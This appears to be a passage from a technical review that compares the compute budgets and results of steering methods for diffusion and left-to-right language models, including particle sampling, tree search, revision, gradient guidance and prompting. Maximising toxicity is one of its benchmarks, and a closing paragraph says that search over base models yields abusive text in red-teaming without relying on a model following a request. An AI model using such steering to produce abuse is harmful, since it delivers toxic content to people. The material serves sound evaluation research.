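The paper's results also allow a comparison between the plain method with 16 drafts and nested sampling with four candidates and four drafts, which use the same number of passes of each kind. With four particles, the plain method's toxic rates were 31% on the guiding classifier and 36% on the held-out one. Nested sampling did worse, at 29% and 21%, and its fully adapted version did better, at 36% and 38%. With eight particles, the plain method reached 67% and 59%, nested sampling 70% and 56%, and the fully adapted version 62% and 55%. No method is consistently ahead on toxicity, and another table in the paper gives 59% instead of 70% for nested sampling with eight particles. When the reward was low perplexity, both versions of nested sampling did better than the plain method, reaching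 33 to 39 compared with 41 to 44.

These totals assume that scoring the candidates requires no extra generator passes. If the sampler makes a new prediction for each candidate before drafting, it needs N · M generator passes per step, or 32 instead of four. It can avoid the extra passes by drafting from the parent's prediction, which is slightly out of date. The paper does not specify which approach the sampler uses.

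The best-of-n baseline is doubtful for another reason. Its toxic rate of 2.2% matches the figure that Singhal and colleagues published for best-of-4. The base model's toxic rate of 0.3% and perplexity of 85.3 also match their results, as does the plain particle method's perplexity of 49.0. If these numbers come from the earlier paper, they describe 50-token texts generated in 1,000 steps, while the new methods generated 100 tokens in 50 steps.

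A rerun could have given best-of-n many more draws. Nested sampling with four particles takes 6,600 generator and classifier passes combined per run. At 50 generator passes and one classifier pass per text, that is enough for 129 independent texts. If the base rate of toxic text is still 0.3% with 50 steps, the chance that at least one of them is toxic is 32%, rising to 48% at a base rate of 0.5%. Best-of-n might match the 39% that nested sampling reaches on MDLM if classifier passes counted as much as generator passes. It would still fall well short of the plain method with eight particles, whose 2,000 passes are enough for only 39 independent texts.

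The fully adapted version's strongest result is on long texts. With eight particles and a classifier that read the last 300 tokens, it made 47% of texts toxic, compared with 30% for nested sampling and 29% for the plain method. The weighting in an earlier tutorial mistakenly leaves out the parent's estimate. With four particles and eight candidates, using that weighting cut the toxic rate from 39% to 17% for the same amount of computation.

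### Tree search and revision

TReASURe keeps a few unfinished texts, tries several tokens at one position in each, and continues with the highest-scoring results. The table shows its scores on 128-token texts from MDLM.

| Texts kept, particles or draws | Toxic: best-of-n | Toxic: plain particle method | Toxic: TReASURe | Positive: best-of-n | Positive: plain particle method | Positive: TReASURe |
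|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 64.0% | 22.1% | 20.0% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 93.3% | 32.9% | 36.3% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 48.4% | 49.3% | 100% |
| 16 | 11.1% | 9.7% | 100% | 65.6% | 61.3% | 100% |

The TReASURe paper leaves classifier passes out of its compute count because all the methods use them, but some use far more than others. The largest tree search keeps 16 texts and tries 20 tokens for each, so it needs about 41,000 classifier passes over 128 steps, while best-of-16 needs 16. Tree search still comes out ahead when these passes are counted. The smallest search makes 64% of texts toxic with about 1,540 classifier and language-model passes combined, while best-of-16 reaches 11.1% with about 16,000.

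The size of the lead is less certain, because the plain particle method did unusually badly. It made 1.6% of texts toxic with four particles and 4.0% with eight, compared with 23.0% and 53.4% in Singhal and colleagues' results and 25% and 57% in the nested Monte Carlo paper. Longer texts are harder to make toxic, but length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the plain method still reached 29% with eight particles in the 300-token test. In the TReASURe comparison, it also did worse than best-of-n at three of these four budgets.

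The competing methods also took 1,000 steps to generate 128 tokens. Dang and colleagues found that using fewer steps and more particles usually works better, including for best-of-n. At 128 steps per text, best-of-n could have drawn about 15 samples with the compute used for best-of-2. The paper also used the same classifier as reward and judge, which favours a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidates.

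TReASURe normally fills the gaps in each branch with the parent's prediction. In a further test with two texts kept, making a new prediction for each of five branches raised the toxic rate from 64.0% to 93.3%, but it also raised the number of generator passes per step from two to ten. Keeping four texts and reusing the parent's predictions gave the same 93.3% with four passes per step.

Lee and colleagues' IterRef masks and rewrites parts of an unfinished text. Its compute budget was counted more strictly because it includes the classifier. On MDLM, IterRef matched the toxic rate of the plain particle method with an eighth of the computation. For positive sentiment, IterRef with 2,000 passes beat all four rivals (best-of-n, the plain particle method and two other searches) with 32,000. Lee and colleagues left trajectory refinement out of the MDLM comparison because their own implementation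 gave results far from the published ones. IterRef's advantage on toxicity shrank at larger budgets because its toxic rate was about the same at 32,000 passes as at 8,000.

How a method divides its compute budget can matter as much as the choice of method. Lee and colleagues, working with LLaDA-8B, split one budget between the number of successive revisions and the number of candidates for each.

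| Revisions | Candidates each | Toxic | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 46.7% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 4 | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 34.3% | 62.0% |

Tuning this split for a new method while leaving competing methods at their published settings could by itself create a large lead. Lee and colleagues took the competing methods' settings from the original papers, although those papers had used other text lengths and models.

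Another of their tests may not have used equal budgets. It compares revising at one point in the process with revising at 50 evenly spaced points. Revising at 50 points made 65.0% of texts toxic, compared with at most 37.6% for any single point. But the listed settings give 500 revisions with six candidates each for a single point, or 3,000 candidates, and 25 revisions with six candidates each at each of the 50 points, or 7,500. Unless one of these settings is a misprint, the 50-point version had two and a half times as many candidates.

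No study compares IterRef with TReASURe directly, but both papers used MDLM, 128-token texts and the same toxicity classifier. TReASURe with four texts kept reached 93.3% with about 3,600 passes in Lee and colleagues' unit, while the even version of IterRef reached 65.0% at a stated budget of 4,000. This suggests that tree search is ahead, but the plain particle method's scores differ so much between papers that the setup could account for a gap of this size.

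### What a stopwatch shows

The compute used by gradient guidance is hard to count in model passes. At each step, the method completes the unfinished text, scores it with a reward model and works backwards through that model to find which tokens would raise the score. Thaker and colleagues timed it on two instruction-tuned diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. Their three benchmarks tested general answer quality, not sentiment or toxicity. Every method wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reported reward is for the best one.

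| Benchmark, Dream-7B | Best-of-4 without guidance | Guidance for every token | FastGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 1.52 in 10.8 s | 2.53 in 37.3 s | 2.08 in 9.6 s |
| RM-Bench | 4.41 in 6.3 s | 5.42 in 22.9 s | 4.70 in 6.2 s |
| Reward-Bench-2 | 2.60 in 5.5 s | 3.39 in 20.4 s | 3.25 in 7.3 s |

Full guidance took about three and a half times as long as unguided generation, so at equal time it should be compared with best-of-14 rather than best-of-4. If the rewards for one prompt follow a bell curve, going from four draws to 14 raises the best reward by about 0.67 standard deviations. On JudgeBench, that would erase guidance's entire lead if rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5 points or more.

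FastGuide saves time by computing the guidance once for up to eight tokens. After revealing each token, it updates the model's predictions only near the positions that matter, and it postpones any token whose prediction has become uncertain. Each round takes one full generator pass, one guidance computation and up to seven partial passes. Measuring running time includes the partial passes without the arbitrary weight that a count of passes would require. FastGuide took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long as best-of-4 and achieved slightly higher reward.

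A separate language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. Across the three benchmarks and two generators, FastGuide's rating was between 0.02 points lower and 0.05 points higher than that of best-of-4. Full guidance did better by 0.03 to 0.09 points. At equal time, FastGuide gets a higher reward than best-of-4, but there is little sign that its answers are better.

### Left-to-right models

For models that generate text from left to right, older timings were already strong evidence for best-of-n over gradient methods. In tests by Krause and colleagues, PPLM took 52 times as long as the plain model, which could have generated 52 texts in that time. If 12% of the plain model's texts have the desired attribute, at least one of 52 will have it 99.9% of the time. GeDi took only 1.6 times as long as the plain model, so the equal-time comparison is with one or two texts.

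Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter, which removes tokens with a low predicted chance of a safe ending, with three other ways of using the same predictions. They report that all the methods required comparable amounts of computation. The predictor is a three-layer network that takes the generator's hidden states as input, so it adds negligible computation. Most of the extra computation comes from running the generator on candidate tokens that the method then rejects.

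| Prompts | Harmless, no control | Harmless, controlled decoding | Harmless, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

With standard errors of two to three points, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clear. Controlled decoding, which raises the probability of promising tokens without banning any, also ran at the weakest of the five strengths tried elsewhere. The researchers had chosen settings that put a similar limit on predicted safety. Across the full range of strengths, the filter kept its text closest to the base model's for a given level of safety, but its balance of safety and helpfulness was often no better than the other methods'. The Llama model that labelled the predictor's training data also judged the results, so all the methods may have benefited from its mistakes.

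### When training becomes cheaper

A sampling method pays for control again with every text, while training pays once in advance. If training costs C, a guided text costs g and an ordinary text costs b, training is cheaper after

C / (g − b)

texts. The film-review experiment from the DPO paper gives an idea of the scale. Take the cost of running the generator over one text as the unit. The researchers first generated 100,000 texts, which costs 100,000 units. Training on a text costs about three units, and the frozen copy of the model has to read it too, so each pair of texts costs about eight. One run through the 150,000 pairs then costs 1.2 million units, for a total of 1.3 million. Best-of-8 spends seven extra units on each text, so training becomes cheaper after about 186,000 texts. Compared with best-of-64, it becomes cheaper after about 21,000. (These figures leave out the classifier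 and any failed training runs.)

For a diffusion model that takes 1,000 steps, generating the training texts would be the main use of compute, at 100 million passes for 100,000 texts. Feynman–Kac steering with eight particles and 16 drafts takes 14,400 passes per text, 13,400 more than plain generation. If 100,000 training texts are enough, training uses less total compute than steering after about 7,500 generated texts.

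Methods that guide the generator with a learned value function also need compute up front to train that function. RE-Control collected responses to 349,000 prompts for this training. Best-of-1,024, the setting Kanai and colleagues used, would generate the same number of responses for only 341 prompts.

A typical benchmark run of 300 texts is far below all but the last of these break-even points, so guided sampling appears to use less compute than training. A service that generates millions of texts is far above them, but every new attribute or strength of control requires another training run. The calculation also assumes that the trained model reaches the same attribute score as the guided one, which none of the diffusion model studies discussed here tested.

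### Asking for the attribute

Prompting an instruction-tuned model takes the least compute of the alternatives. It adds perhaps 20 tokens to the input, while FUDGE needs 10,000 classifier evaluations for a 50-token text. Given that difference, prompting would come out ahead even if the two scored equally, and in the 2024 ratings that Ashok and Póczos collected, it scored slightly higher than FUDGE on the same model for both attributes.

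More recent work on steering mostly omits a comparison with simply instructing the model. The four studies of MDLM, which cannot follow instructions, compare their methods with best-of-n and other searches. LLaDA-8B comes in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Dang and colleagues used the tuned version for arithmetic problems but the base version for sentiment and toxicity, where a one-line request to the tuned version would have been the obvious comparison. Einbinder and colleagues started from models that were already 76% to 86% harmless without control, but did not test how much an instruction to be careful would improve on that.

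Prompting is less competitive with search in red-teaming, because an instruction-tuned model may refuse to write abuse, while search over a base model doesn't require the model to follow a request. Refusal isn't an obstacle for positive sentiment, and prompting can be combined with best-of-n. If a request made only half of a model's texts positive, eight samples would include at least one positive text 99.6% of the time. MDLM needed 64 samples to reach that rate without a request.
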